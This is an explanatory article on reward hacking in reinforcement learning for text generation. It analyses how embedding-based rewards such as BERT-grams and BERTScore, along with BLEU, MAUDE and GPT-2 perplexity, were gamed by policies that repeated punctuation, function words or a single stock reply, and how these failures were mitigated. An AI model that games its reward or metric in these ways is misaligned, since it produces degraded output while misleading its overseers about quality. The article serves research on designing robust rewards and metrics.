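# Reward hacking by repeating function words and punctuation when the reward compares contextual token embeddings

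## How a reward is computed from token embeddings

A text generator trained by reinforcement learning learns from a reward, a score that a program gives each text the generator writes. One way to compute the reward is to compare that text with a human-written reference using embeddings, the vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model such as Google's BERT assigns to tokens. Tokens are the units such a model reads and writes, and each is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In *BERT as a Teacher*, Schmidt and Hofmann (2020) trained a generator at ETH Zürich on an embedding reward alone, and its text kept repeating function words (words with a mainly grammatical use, like "the" and "of"), other very common words and punctuation. This looks like reward hacking, which means scoring high on the reward with output that its designers would not accept as good.

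### Learning from one number per sentence

In reinforcement learning the generator goes by the name of policy. It usually starts out as a model that has already learned to predict the next token of human-written text. The policy writes a sentence by sampling one token after another, the reward function turns the finished sentence into a single number, and an update to the policy's parameters makes that sentence likelier or less likely in future. The classic rule for the update, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, apply it to language models in a form that treats the whole text as one action:

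$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,(r(y) - b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is a sampled text, $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability the policy gives it, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $b$ is a baseline. The right-hand factor is the direction that moves the parameters $\theta$ to make $y$ more likely. The bracketed factor determines how far to move them, and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one.

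The baseline is needed because many rewards are never negative. Without it, the update would increase the probability of every sampled sentence, including bad ones, and only the differences between these increases would be useful. Ahmadian and colleagues describe a running average of past rewards as a simple baseline, while Schmidt and Hofmann use the mean reward of the sentences sampled in the same step. If three sentences score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, their mean is 0.70, so the update makes the first less likely and the third more likely, and the second contributes nothing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the right-hand factor averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so a baseline that does not depend on the sampled text reduces noise without changing the expected update.

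The formula doesn't account for why the third sentence scored 0.80. If a stray comma added the extra 0.1, the update raises the probability of the comma along with everything else in the sentence, and over many steps the comma is the feature that high-scoring sentences share.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designers want, from the proxy used in training. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all policies that choose their actions at random with some probability, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. So no informative proxy is safe in general, and the safety of a particular proxy depends on whether training reaches outputs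 where it diverges from the true reward.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, use a looser definition, in which the model produces poor text with undesirable patterns during training while its reward converges to a high value. They prefer "gaming" because "hacking" also covers programs that tamper with the reward itself. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same shift of probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy and degrade the real objective. They trace it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The looser definition is easier to apply to text because the true reward is a reader's verdict, which would be very expensive to collect at every training step.

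In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) trained Blenderbot, then a leading dialogue system, using the score from MAUDE as the reward. MAUDE is a trained model that rates a reply from the conversation alone, without a reference reply. On the DailyDialog dataset, the policy learned to give the same reply to everything, a good wish followed by "What kind of car did you get?" MAUDE scored this reply 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.898 for human replies and 0.664 for Blenderbot before this training. The team ran each experiment ten times and kept the run with the highest reward, so the result shows that the policy can collapse this way, but not how often it does. With another metric, called ATT, the fixed reply on the same dataset was a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and a few recurring words.

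### Counting shared words

Earlier rewards for text mostly counted words. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed to evaluate machine translation. Its core is precision, the share of the output's words that also occur in a reference. An output that only repeats a function word can get perfect plain precision. The example in *BLEU* is "the" written seven times, with "The cat is on the mat" as a reference. All seven words occur in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7.

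BLEU closes the hole by clipping. A word earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in the sentence about the cat, so five of the seven repeats earn nothing and precision falls to 2/7. BLEU computes the same clipped precision for sequences of two, three and four words. The pair "the the" occurs in no reference, which gives a two-word precision of 0. With $p_n$ for the clipped precision of sequences of $n$ words, the score is

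$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big)$$

The exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions, so the whole score is zero if any one of them is zero. An individual sentence can therefore score zero even when it partly matches the reference, so researchers who use BLEU as a reward usually smooth the counts slightly.

BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Papineni and colleagues show why it is needed with another example made of function words, the two-word output "of the", which has perfect one-word and two-word precision against references of 16 to 18 words. BP is 1 for an output longer than the reference and otherwise $e^{1-\text{reference length}/\text{output length}}$, which is less than 0.001 for "of the".

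ROUGE, the usual counterpart for summaries, instead measures recall, the share of the reference's words or word sequences that appear in the output.

Both count a word as either matching or not, with no credit for similar meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second is a paraphrase. The first shares two words and a two-word sequence with the reference, while the second shares only "cars".

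This all-or-nothing matching can also withhold a useful training signal. When a policy moves from a wrong word to a near-synonym of the right one, its output improves, but its reward may not change. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) took eight candidate English translations of each German sentence in a validation set and compared the scores of every pair. The two scores differed in 85.1% of pairs under BLEU and in 99.0% under their own reward, which compares embeddings. An embedding reward distinguishes more candidates because it can give partial credit for a synonym.

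Word counting can still be useful as a reward. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested how often various metrics gave the higher score to whichever of two chatbot replies a human user preferred. BLEU with five machine-written references did so 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a dedicated reward model with eight billion parameters and 65.1% for always picking the longer reply. BERTScore, an embedding metric, did about as well as BLEU when each had one reference. Still, people moved to embeddings partly to reduce reward hacking. Word-overlap rewards had led to relevant words without fluent text around them, and Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, credits semantic similarity metrics with significantly reducing reward hacking. He says this in a historical survey and did not measure it himself, but it shows what people expected of the new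 rewards.

### Comparing vectors

Older embedding methods stored one vector per word, so "bank" had the same vector whether the sentence was about money or a river. A contextual embedding depends on the whole sentence. BERT gives each token a starting vector, then mixes in information from the other tokens at each layer. Schmidt and Hofmann tested this on 500,000 sentences by finding the occurrences of "bank" with embeddings closest to the one in "he went to a bank to get more money". In all six of the nearest sentences, "bank" meant the financial kind. When they searched from a sentence about swimming near a river, it meant the edge of the water in all six. They also found that different words used with similar meanings, such as "lowers", "sinks" and "descends", had embeddings close together. Function words and punctuation marks get contextual vectors too, so the vector for "the" or a comma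 depends on the sentence it appears in.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If all vectors already have length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product $\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{v}$.

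### BERTScore and its matching rule

BERTScore turns these similarities between tokens into a score for a whole text. Let the generated text have $m$ tokens with vectors $\mathbf{y}_1, \dots, \mathbf{y}_m$ and the reference $k$ tokens with vectors $\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_k$, all of length 1. Zhang and colleagues define

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{y}_j^\top \mathbf{z}_i \qquad R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{z}_i^\top \mathbf{y}_j \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

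Precision $P$ is computed by matching each generated token to the most similar reference token and averaging these similarities. Recall $R$ is computed the same way, but matches each reference token to the most similar generated token. $F_1$ combines the two and is low if either is low.

The procedure is called greedy matching because each token is matched to the most similar token in the other text, regardless of how other tokens are matched. *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (2020) compares it with ROUGE, treating both as ways of aligning tokens. In ROUGE, each token can align with at most one other. BERTScore has no such limit and no equivalent of BLEU's clipping, so several generated tokens can all match the same reference token and each receive full credit.

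If every "the" had the same vector, each of the seven repeats of "the" would exactly match a "the" in the sentence about the cat, and precision would again be 7/7. Contextual vectors lower the precision because a "the" among six others has a different vector from a "the" before "cat". The size of the drop depends on how much the vectors of words like "the" change with context, which the formula doesn't determine.

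Adding a token to the output raises precision whenever the new token's best similarity is above the current average. For example, if ten tokens average 0.80 (invented figures), appending a comma whose best match is 0.95 raises precision to about 0.81. Two more such commas raise it to about 0.83, even if the reference contains only one comma. Recall partly protects against this, because an output of nothing but commas leaves the reference's nouns and verbs poorly matched. But once the output covers the reference, extra tokens can lower the maxima in $R$ only by changing the vectors of their neighbours.

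The choice of recall, precision or $F_1$ as the reward matters because, even in ordinary evaluation, they can differ widely in how well they match human judgement. On twelve image-captioning systems, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation with human judgement of 0.89 for recall, −0.11 for precision and 0.32 for $F_1$, but they recommend $F_1$ for translation, where it was the most reliable. All of these correlations come from the outputs of systems built to write good captions or translations, and a policy may well produce text unlike any of them during reinforcement learning.

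### Which tokens fill the average

In the formulas above every token counts equally. A tagged sentence shows what that means in practice:

> The [function, stop] bank [content] closed [content] despite [function] the [function, stop] appeals [content] of [function, stop] its [function, stop] customers [content] . [punctuation]

Content words, such as nouns, main verbs and adjectives, carry the topic. Stop words are listed, very frequent words that text-processing programs often ignore. Most stop words are function words, but many lists leave out the function word "despite", and some include common verbs such as "say". Punctuation marks are also tokens. Six of the ten tokens in the example are function words or punctuation, so they make up 60% of the average.

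BERTScore has an optional correction for this, inverse document frequency or idf weighting, which gives a token less weight the more reference sentences contain it. With $M$ reference sentences,

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of reference sentences that contain } w}{M}\right)$$

A full stop that occurs in every one of 1,000 reference sentences has a weight of $-\log 1 = 0$. A noun that occurs in ten of them has a weight of $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6. (Zhang and colleagues add a small smoothing term for tokens that no reference contains.) Recall then becomes a weighted average:

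$$R_{\text{idf}} = \frac{\sum_{i} \text{idf}(z_i)\, \max_{j}\, \mathbf{z}_i^\top \mathbf{y}_j}{\sum_{i} \text{idf}(z_i)}$$

Precision changes in the same way, but uses the weights of the generated tokens instead of the reference tokens. All the weights come from the references only, so a policy cannot change a token's weight by repeating it.

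## The 2020 experiment that reported repeated stop words and punctuation

Schmidt and Hofmann trained a generator to write single sentences that could pass for sentences from BooksCorpus, a large collection of books. The generator had no source text to translate or summarise, a setup called unconditional generation. Every training sentence therefore counted as a reference, which gave them 500,000 references. BERTScore compares an output with only one or a handful. Schmidt and Hofmann chose the task to see how well a reward works with many references at once.

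### Condensing the training text into BERT-grams

Their starting point is a comparison of an output $s$ with a single reference $s^*$ of the same length $T$, position by position. With $\phi_s(t)$ for the contextual embedding of the token at position $t$, the reward is

$$R(s, s^*) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\gamma\,\|\phi_s(t) - \phi_{s^*}(t)\|^2\big)$$

This uses the squared distance between two vectors, whereas BERTScore uses the cosine of the angle between them. A distance of zero gives a credit of 1, and the credit falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by the constant $\gamma$.

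With many references, the natural reward is the score against whichever reference fits best. BLEU can compute something close to this cheaply, because it only needs a table of the highest count of each word sequence in any one reference. Contextual embeddings allow no such table, since every occurrence of a word has its own vector. Comparing each output with all 500,000 embedded sentences at every training step would be infeasible, so Schmidt and Hofmann condensed the training text first:

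1. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, embeds every training sentence, which gives one vector for each occurrence of each token.
2. The vectors go into groups by token, so all the vectors for "bank" are in one group and all those for the full stop in another.
3. A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, splits each group into at most $K = 100$ clusters and keeps the centre of each. Schmidt and Hofmann call these centres BERT-grams, and each stands for one typical use of the word.
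4. During training, DistilBERT embeds the generated sentence, and each token earns credit for its distance to the nearest BERT-gram of the same token.
5. The reward is the average credit over all positions.

If $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $c^{w}_k$ is the $k$-th BERT-gram of token $w$, the result is

$$R(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{k}\, \exp\big(-\gamma\,\|\phi_s(t) - c^{w_t}_k\|^2\big)$$

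The amount of computation depends on $K$ and the length of the output, and no longer on the number of references. The sum also gives each token its own credit, which Schmidt and Hofmann count as an advantage over BLEU. BLEU scores whole sequences, so a researcher who wants a reward per token has to measure how the score changes as the sentence grows. For a perfect output, the precision is already 1 after the first token, so later tokens seem to add nothing.

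In the original version, one reference sentence has to fit the output at every position. The BERT-grams shortcut instead matches each token to its own nearest centre. As a side effect, a ten-token output can get credit from ten unrelated training sentences. The tokens are then connected only through their embeddings, each of which depends on the surrounding words.

Schmidt and Hofmann tested how strongly token embeddings depend on the surrounding words. They replaced one random word in each of 64,000 sentences, which noticeably changed the embeddings of about seven words. They also spliced together halves of unrelated Wikipedia sentences that shared a conjunction, such as a first half about aircraft safety and a second half about hotel rooms. Across one million real and one million spliced sentences, the real ones received significantly higher rewards, even at positions more than ten tokens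 from the conjunction. BLEU also differed between the two groups, but by about a tenth as much.

So the reward is sensitive to coherence in text that is mostly well formed. But the test sentences were human-written, apart from one swapped word or one splice. A policy in training can produce a row of full stops, and these tests don't show how the reward would score that.

### The training runs

The policy was a GRU, a fairly small recurrent network that processes a sentence one token at a time. It was trained on 500,000 BooksCorpus sentences of 9 to 13 tokens, first with 5,000 steps of cross-entropy training (predicting the next token of human-written text) and then with REINFORCE.

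A policy trained only to maximise its reward could end up writing the same high-scoring sentence every time. Schmidt and Hofmann therefore added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping many continuations probable, with a strength $\beta$ of 0.0065. They made the bonus shrink with token position $t$ in proportion to $t^{-3/4}$, so the tenth token gets 18% of the first token's bonus. They describe training as extremely sensitive to this setting and call balancing diversity and quality their biggest challenge.

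Schmidt and Hofmann also didn't let the policy choose the length of its output. For each sentence, the program drew a length from the distribution in the training data and passed it to the policy. It cut off outputs that ran over and padded short ones with a symbol that never occurs in the data and so gets little reward. This stops the policy from raising its average reward by stopping after one safe word. It may also encourage filler, since a policy that finishes its sentence in seven tokens but was assigned eleven must put something in the last four places, and punctuation is an obvious candidate. They don't discuss this possibility.

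### The reported failure

When they used BERT-grams alone as the reward, the outputs often repeated stop words (common function words) and especially punctuation marks. They write that such tokens "seem to be embedded differently" from other words, and cite Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), which found that the vectors of stop words are among those that vary most with context.

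The researchers give no repetition rate or sample outputs for this run, and the appendix only has samples from the other policies. They also don't test whether the embeddings caused the repetition, for instance by leaving punctuation out of the average. The run's settings are uncertain too, because they report the strength of the entropy bonus, and the $\gamma$ of 0.06 that worked best with it, only for the later runs that included BLEU. The repetition itself is credible, since they saw the outputs and changed their method because of it. Their explanation is a conjecture, which they indicate with the word "seem".

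### What the formula permits

The BERT-gram reward is a kind of precision. It measures how well generated tokens fit the training text, and it has no recall term to measure how much of a reference the output covers.

A recall term is hard to include with so many references, because no single sentence could cover them all. Papineni and colleagues found the same problem with only three references. If these are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output with the highest recall is "I always invariably perpetually do", which is worse than any of them. BLEU therefore also omits recall, and relies on its brevity penalty and on clipping. Unlike BERTScore, which has a recall term, the BERT-gram reward doesn't penalize missing nouns and verbs.

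The reward also has no equivalent of clipping, so any number of tokens can earn full credit from the same BERT-gram. Jin and Gildea, of the University of Rochester, criticize BERTScore for the same feature and find that its greedy matching can give outputs too much credit. They also note that earlier systems trained on semantic similarity produced repetitive outputs.

An example with invented distances shows how far this can go. Suppose that a full stop or a function word typically lies at a squared distance of 5 from its nearest BERT-gram and a content word at 20. With $\gamma = 0.06$ the first earns $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74, and the second $e^{-1.2}$, or 0.30. An output of ten full stops then averages 0.74. A normal sentence with eight content words and two function words averages

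$$\frac{8 \times 0.30 + 2 \times 0.74}{10} \approx 0.39$$

The policy can learn this without first sampling ten full stops, because each full stop that replaces a content word raises the average by about 0.04 (as long as the other distances stay the same). Sampled sentences with one extra full stop therefore tend to score above their batch's mean, and REINFORCE makes them more likely.

This explanation assumes that frequent tokens lie closer to their BERT-grams. If they lay farther away, the same formula would reward strings of nouns. A full stop surrounded by full stops also has an unusual context, which should move its vector away from the centres. It is unclear how far, because repeated punctuation is fairly normal in this corpus. Novels contain ellipses, and BERT's tokenizer splits each double quotation mark in BooksCorpus into two tokens. With 100 BERT-grams for the full stop, one could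 well represent a full stop that follows another.

The clustering step may also favour frequent tokens, whatever BERT does with them. A word that occurs 80 times in the training text can have up to 80 BERT-grams, each of them a single occurrence. The full stop occurs in most sentences, so each of its 100 BERT-grams is the mean of thousands of vectors. Suppose the vectors for one kind of use scatter around their mean with an average squared distance of $\sigma^2$. A new vector of that kind then lies at an expected squared distance of

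$$\sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\Big)$$

from a centre that averages $n$ others. For a single occurrence this is $2\sigma^2$, and for thousands it is practically $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is 10 for both tokens, the rare word sits at 20 and earns 0.30, while the full stop sits at 10 and earns 0.55. The calculation ignores the choice of the nearest among many centres, and a frequent token whose uses vary more will have a larger $\sigma^2$, which works against it. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and Schmidt and Hofmann published no distances that would answer it.

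### Mixing in BLEU

To remedy this, Schmidt and Hofmann gave BERT-grams a weight of 0.25 in the reward and BLEU the rest. Their version of BLEU has no brevity penalty, which is hardly necessary when the program sets the output length. They smoothed the BLEU counts with NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. The first n-gram length without any match gets a count of 1/2 instead of 0, the next gets 1/4, and so on.

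If no training sentence has more than one full stop, clipping counts only one of the ten full stops as a match, so the single-token precision is 1/10. None of the nine pairs, eight triples or seven quadruples matches, so their smoothed precisions are 0.5/9, 0.25/8 and 0.125/7. The geometric mean of the four precisions is 0.04.

The normal sentence scores much higher because most of its short sequences occur somewhere in the 500,000 references. If all ten tokens match, along with seven of the nine pairs, four of the eight triples and one of the seven quadruples, its BLEU is 0.49.

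| Output (invented example) | BERT-grams alone | BLEU alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten full stops | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Normal ten-token sentence | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The mixture reverses the order, and does so with room to spare. The normal sentence would stay ahead with any BLEU above 0.16.

This protection can fail because, with half a million references, a single odd sentence can set the limit at which BLEU clips a count. If one training sentence ended in five full stops in a row, the ten full stops would get a BLEU of 0.39 and a mixed reward of 0.48, which would put them ahead again. Schmidt and Hofmann don't report the length of the longest run of full stops in their data.

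### Results of the mixture

They compared the mixture with BLEU alone and with the same policy after cross-entropy training only. They measured quality by perplexity under GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and a value of 118 means that GPT-2's next-token predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among 118 options. They measured diversity by the share of distinct sentences, two-token sequences and four-token sequences in batches of 600 outputs.

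| | GPT-2 perplexity | Distinct sentences | Distinct pairs | Distinct quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-grams and BLEU | 118 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| BLEU alone | 224 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Cross-entropy training | 944 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Real data | 111 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Adding BERT-grams to the BLEU reward evidently helped. The mixture has about half the perplexity of BLEU alone, and its outputs are slightly more varied, so a further loss of variety can't explain the lower perplexity. Schmidt and Hofmann also observed that the BLEU part of the reward levelled off early in training, unlike the BERT-gram part. They attributed this to the difficulty of representing so many references with counts.

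Both reinforcement-learning policies lost most of their variety, though. The paper describes the ratios for pairs and quadruples as averages per sentence, but the numbers only make sense for the whole batch. A real sentence of about nine tokens almost never contains the same pair twice, so its ratio would be close to 1, not 0.74. If the ratios are for the whole batch, 0.21 means that the mixture's 600 outputs contain about a fifth as many different quadruples as they would if none recurred. These ratios mostly measure repetition across sentences. The paper has no separate measure of repetition within a sentence, which was the original complaint.

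### Why perplexity can miss repetition

Schmidt and Hofmann warn against taking a perplexity of 118, compared with 111 for real data, as a sign of near-human quality, because GPT-2 does not detect all forms of degenerate text. Their examples are repeated short sequences and repeated punctuation, as in "he went away.....". They don't say which policy wrote that line, so the mixture may not have removed the fault completely.

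They say that GPT-2 sometimes gives such text "unreasonably high perplexity", but they apparently meant low perplexity, because high perplexity would flag the text as bad and their point is that GPT-2's perplexity fails to flag it. The work they cite also supports "low". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that GPT-2 gives a repeated phrase a higher probability, and therefore a lower perplexity, with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of the phrases tested, including randomly chosen ones. The paper concludes that good generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, and that a lower perplexity is a warning sign.

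Later work shows that even a human-like score is little guarantee of good text. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built a generator with no learning. It prints the 400 most common tokens of a corpus of web pages in order of frequency, beginning with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of", and starts again when it reaches the end of the list. This text scores 19.6, close to the 17.1 of the real web pages. On a second corpus, a cycle of the 64 most common tokens scores 29.4, better than the real text's 56.9. Tokens drawn at random from the 64 most common ones in the web pages score much worse, at 99.9. Repeating the tokens in a fixed order lowers the score, presumably because GPT-2 can copy the list from its first appearance.

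Their texts were 1,024 tokens long for the web pages and 128 for the second corpus, which is long enough to establish a repeating pattern. The outputs in the 2020 experiment averaged about eight tokens, so GPT-2 had much less repetition in its context, and the effect was probably weaker.

Researchers who use this measure now often also report unigram entropy, which is high when a text spreads its tokens over many different words. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) describes this addition as a response to repetitive text, but warns that such measures can still give misleading comparisons when used alone or at a single setting. Unigram entropy would have detected an output of ten full stops, for which it is zero, but it does not detect Franca and Tong's cycle, which has a higher unigram entropy than real text.

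### Templates and direct speech

The outputs of the policy trained on the mixture read worse than their perplexity suggests. Schmidt and Hofmann found that many followed a few templates, often with direct speech. Direct speech occurs in 40% of the training sentences but in 95% of these outputs. The figure was 99% for the policy trained on BLEU alone, so the embeddings don't cause this particular collapse.

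The appendix prints the first 20 outputs of each policy. Under the mixture, 14 of the 20 end with somebody's eyes ("lila's eyes", "irene's eyes"), "wasn't dead" or "i'm scared", ignoring closing quotation marks. Five end with "i'm scared", preceded by "gia", "celtic", "harper", "wizards" or "oklahoma". Sixteen of the 20 contain a closing quotation mark, though none contains an opening one. BLEU alone produced similar templates with different wording. Nine of its 20 samples contain a phrase of the form "X wasn't Y", such as "eliza wasn't stupid" and "danger wasn't joking".

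Almost all the variety in these sentences is in the first word. This fits the entropy bonus, which is largest at the first position and shrinks after that, so a policy can get much of the bonus by starting with a random name and continuing with a stock phrase. The varied first words also explain how 86% of the sentences can be distinct when so few of the quadruples are.

The samples from cross-entropy training are varied but often make no sense, like "acheron had special kind of missing swallow". That explains their perplexity of 944 and makes the drop to 118 less impressive, because a policy can achieve much of that drop by repeating a few phrases it has learned to write correctly.

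None of the 20 samples from the mixture has a run of function words or full stops. This suggests that BLEU suppressed the original failure and left only repetition between sentences, though the sample is small.

Schmidt and Hofmann connect the templates with a general criticism of reinforcement learning for text. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argue that REINFORCE mostly samples tokens that are already likely under the policy, and so has few chances to discover better ones. They predicted that training would make the most probable tokens even more probable, and found this in both simulations and full translation systems. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) also found that such training generally concentrates the probabilities. But the gains in BLEU did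 not follow the degree of concentration, so the policies had also learned from the reward.

The same sampling bias may have contributed to the repetition in the run with BERT-grams alone. After cross-entropy training, a policy samples "the", "to" and full stops far more often than any particular noun, so these are the first tokens whose repetition REINFORCE can encourage. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, since REINFORCE only makes a token more likely if the sentences that contain it score above the batch mean. Repeated function words and punctuation also had to produce a higher reward than the words they replaced, which depends on where BERT places their vectors.

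## How BERT and similar models embed function words and punctuation

In the 2020 experiment, a token received a higher reward the closer its vector was to a BERT-gram, one of up to 100 centres that represent the token's typical uses. The policy repeated stop words and punctuation, so their vectors were presumably closer to such centres than those of the words they replaced. Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, which Schmidt and Hofmann cite, seems to conflict with this. It reports that the vectors of stop words change more from sentence to sentence than those of most other words, which should make them harder to match.

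### Self-similarity

Ethayarajh used sentences from a series of public tests of sentence similarity and kept the words that occur in at least five different contexts. He embedded them with BERT and GPT-2, which have twelve layers each, and with ELMo, an older model with two. For each word he computed the self-similarity, which is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its occurrences. If $w$ occurs in $n$ sentences and $f_\ell(w, j)$ is its vector in sentence $j$ at layer $\ell$, then

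$$\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{1 \le j \lt k \le n} \cos\big(f_\ell(w, j),\, f_\ell(w, k)\big)$$

A model that ignored context would give every word a self-similarity of 1. Lower values are hard to interpret on their own because the embeddings are anisotropic, meaning that even those of unrelated words tend to point in similar directions. If two random words have an average similarity of 0.99, a word with a self-similarity of 0.95 has vectors that are less alike than those of unrelated words, so its context must affect it strongly. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts a baseline, the average similarity of randomly sampled words in the same layer.

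Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, measured this baseline at 0.34 for the last layer of English BERT. One of BERT's 768 dimensions contributes far more to the baseline than any other (0.385, compared with 0.005 for the next largest). Most tokens have a large value in that dimension, which raises their cosine similarity whatever they mean.

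After the correction, self-similarity generally falls towards the upper layers in all three models, and stop words have some of the lowest values in every layer. In ELMo, the five lowest averages belong to "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to". Ethayarajh found this surprising, because these words don't have many meanings. He concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in, rather than its number of meanings, drives the variation in its vectors. "The", for example, can precede almost any noun. He gives no separate result for full stops and commas, although the 2020 policy repeated punctuation most.

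Later work qualifies the explanation. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) compared 418 English words that have one meaning with 418 that have several, using ten sentences for each word. BERT's vectors for a word were more alike across its sentences if the word had only one meaning, even when all ten sentences for an ambiguous word used it in the same sense. The difference remained when they balanced the words for frequency and part of speech. So the number of meanings matters, at least for the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs they tested. They suspect that ambiguous words occur in more varied contexts in BERT's training text, which would bring their result close to Ethayarajh's explanation.

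Word frequency also affects cosine similarity. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, analysed about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a noun or verb. When the word had the same meaning in both sentences, each doubling of its frequency in BERT's training text was associated with a drop of 0.011 in cosine similarity. A word a thousand times as frequent as another would therefore score about 0.11 lower. For the most frequent tenth of the pairs, human annotators judged that the word had the same meaning in 54% of cases, while a cut-off on cosine similarity classified only 25% as having the same meaning.

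Function words are the most frequent words, so their low self-similarity is expected if the trend extends to them. It is harder to tell whether their frequency or their grammatical role causes it. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) examined how a model's word vectors develop during training and found that the vectors of the most frequent words settle first. But frequency and grammatical role are so strongly correlated that the study could not attribute its effects to one or the other.

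### Punctuation and sentence structure

The most direct evidence on punctuation comes from Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*. They grouped the token vectors of a dataset into clusters (27 for BERT), ignoring which token each vector belonged to. Most clusters contained punctuation marks such as full stops and commas. So the vectors of the full stop are spread across much of the space, as one would expect of a token with low self-similarity.

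Rajaee and Pilehvar suspected that the spread of these vectors reflects sentence structure. For example, the full stops in "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing." would have similar vectors because the sentences are built in the same way, though their meanings have little in common. The researchers tested this with 200 groups of six sentences with the same structure but unrelated meanings. For each full stop, comma, "the" and "of", they found the nearest vectors of the same token and counted how many came from the same group. In BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a version of BERT with improved training), the nearest vectors tended to come from sentences of similar structure.

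They then subtracted each cluster's mean and removed its dominant directions, along which its vectors vary most (twelve per cluster for BERT). Fewer nearest neighbours then came from the same structural group, so the dominant directions had carried some of the information about structure.

The same operation made the embeddings better at representing meaning. On STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, the correlation between BERT's scores and the ratings rose from 47.4 to 66.0 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). Most of that gain doesn't require clusters, since an older method that removes dominant directions from the space as a whole reaches 65.5. Using clusters adds only 0.5 points on this benchmark, although it adds 3.7 and 5.3 points on STS 2012 and STS 2013. Rajaee and Pilehvar changed the vectors of all tokens, so the gains don't show how much the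 structural information in function words and punctuation had masked the meaning. The scores also compare averages of all the vectors in a sentence, whereas the rewards discussed here compare individual tokens.

For the BERT-gram reward, the nearest-neighbour test is more informative than the benchmark. Novels contain sentences about many topics, but sentences of 9 to 13 tokens probably have far fewer common structures. If the vector of a full stop mostly reflects structure, one BERT-gram could fit the full stops in thousands of sentences on unrelated topics. A noun whose vector depended more on the topic would be harder to cover with 100 centres. Rajaee and Pilehvar did not run this test on nouns, so the contrast with nouns is an inference.

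### What punctuation stores in larger models

Punctuation vectors can also hold information about a text's content. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested this in the OPT, Phi and Llama families of language models, which, unlike BERT, read only from left to right. They combined a single token's vectors from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners (words like "the" and "a") and worst from nouns.

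They also deleted such tokens from test questions. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 43.0% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. Its accuracy fell to 41.9% without punctuation and to 36.5% without stop words. Part of this loss has nothing to do with stored context, because deleting every "not" or "of" can change a question's meaning. When GPT-4o deleted only the stop words and punctuation marks it classified as safe to remove, accuracy still fell, but only to 40.3%.

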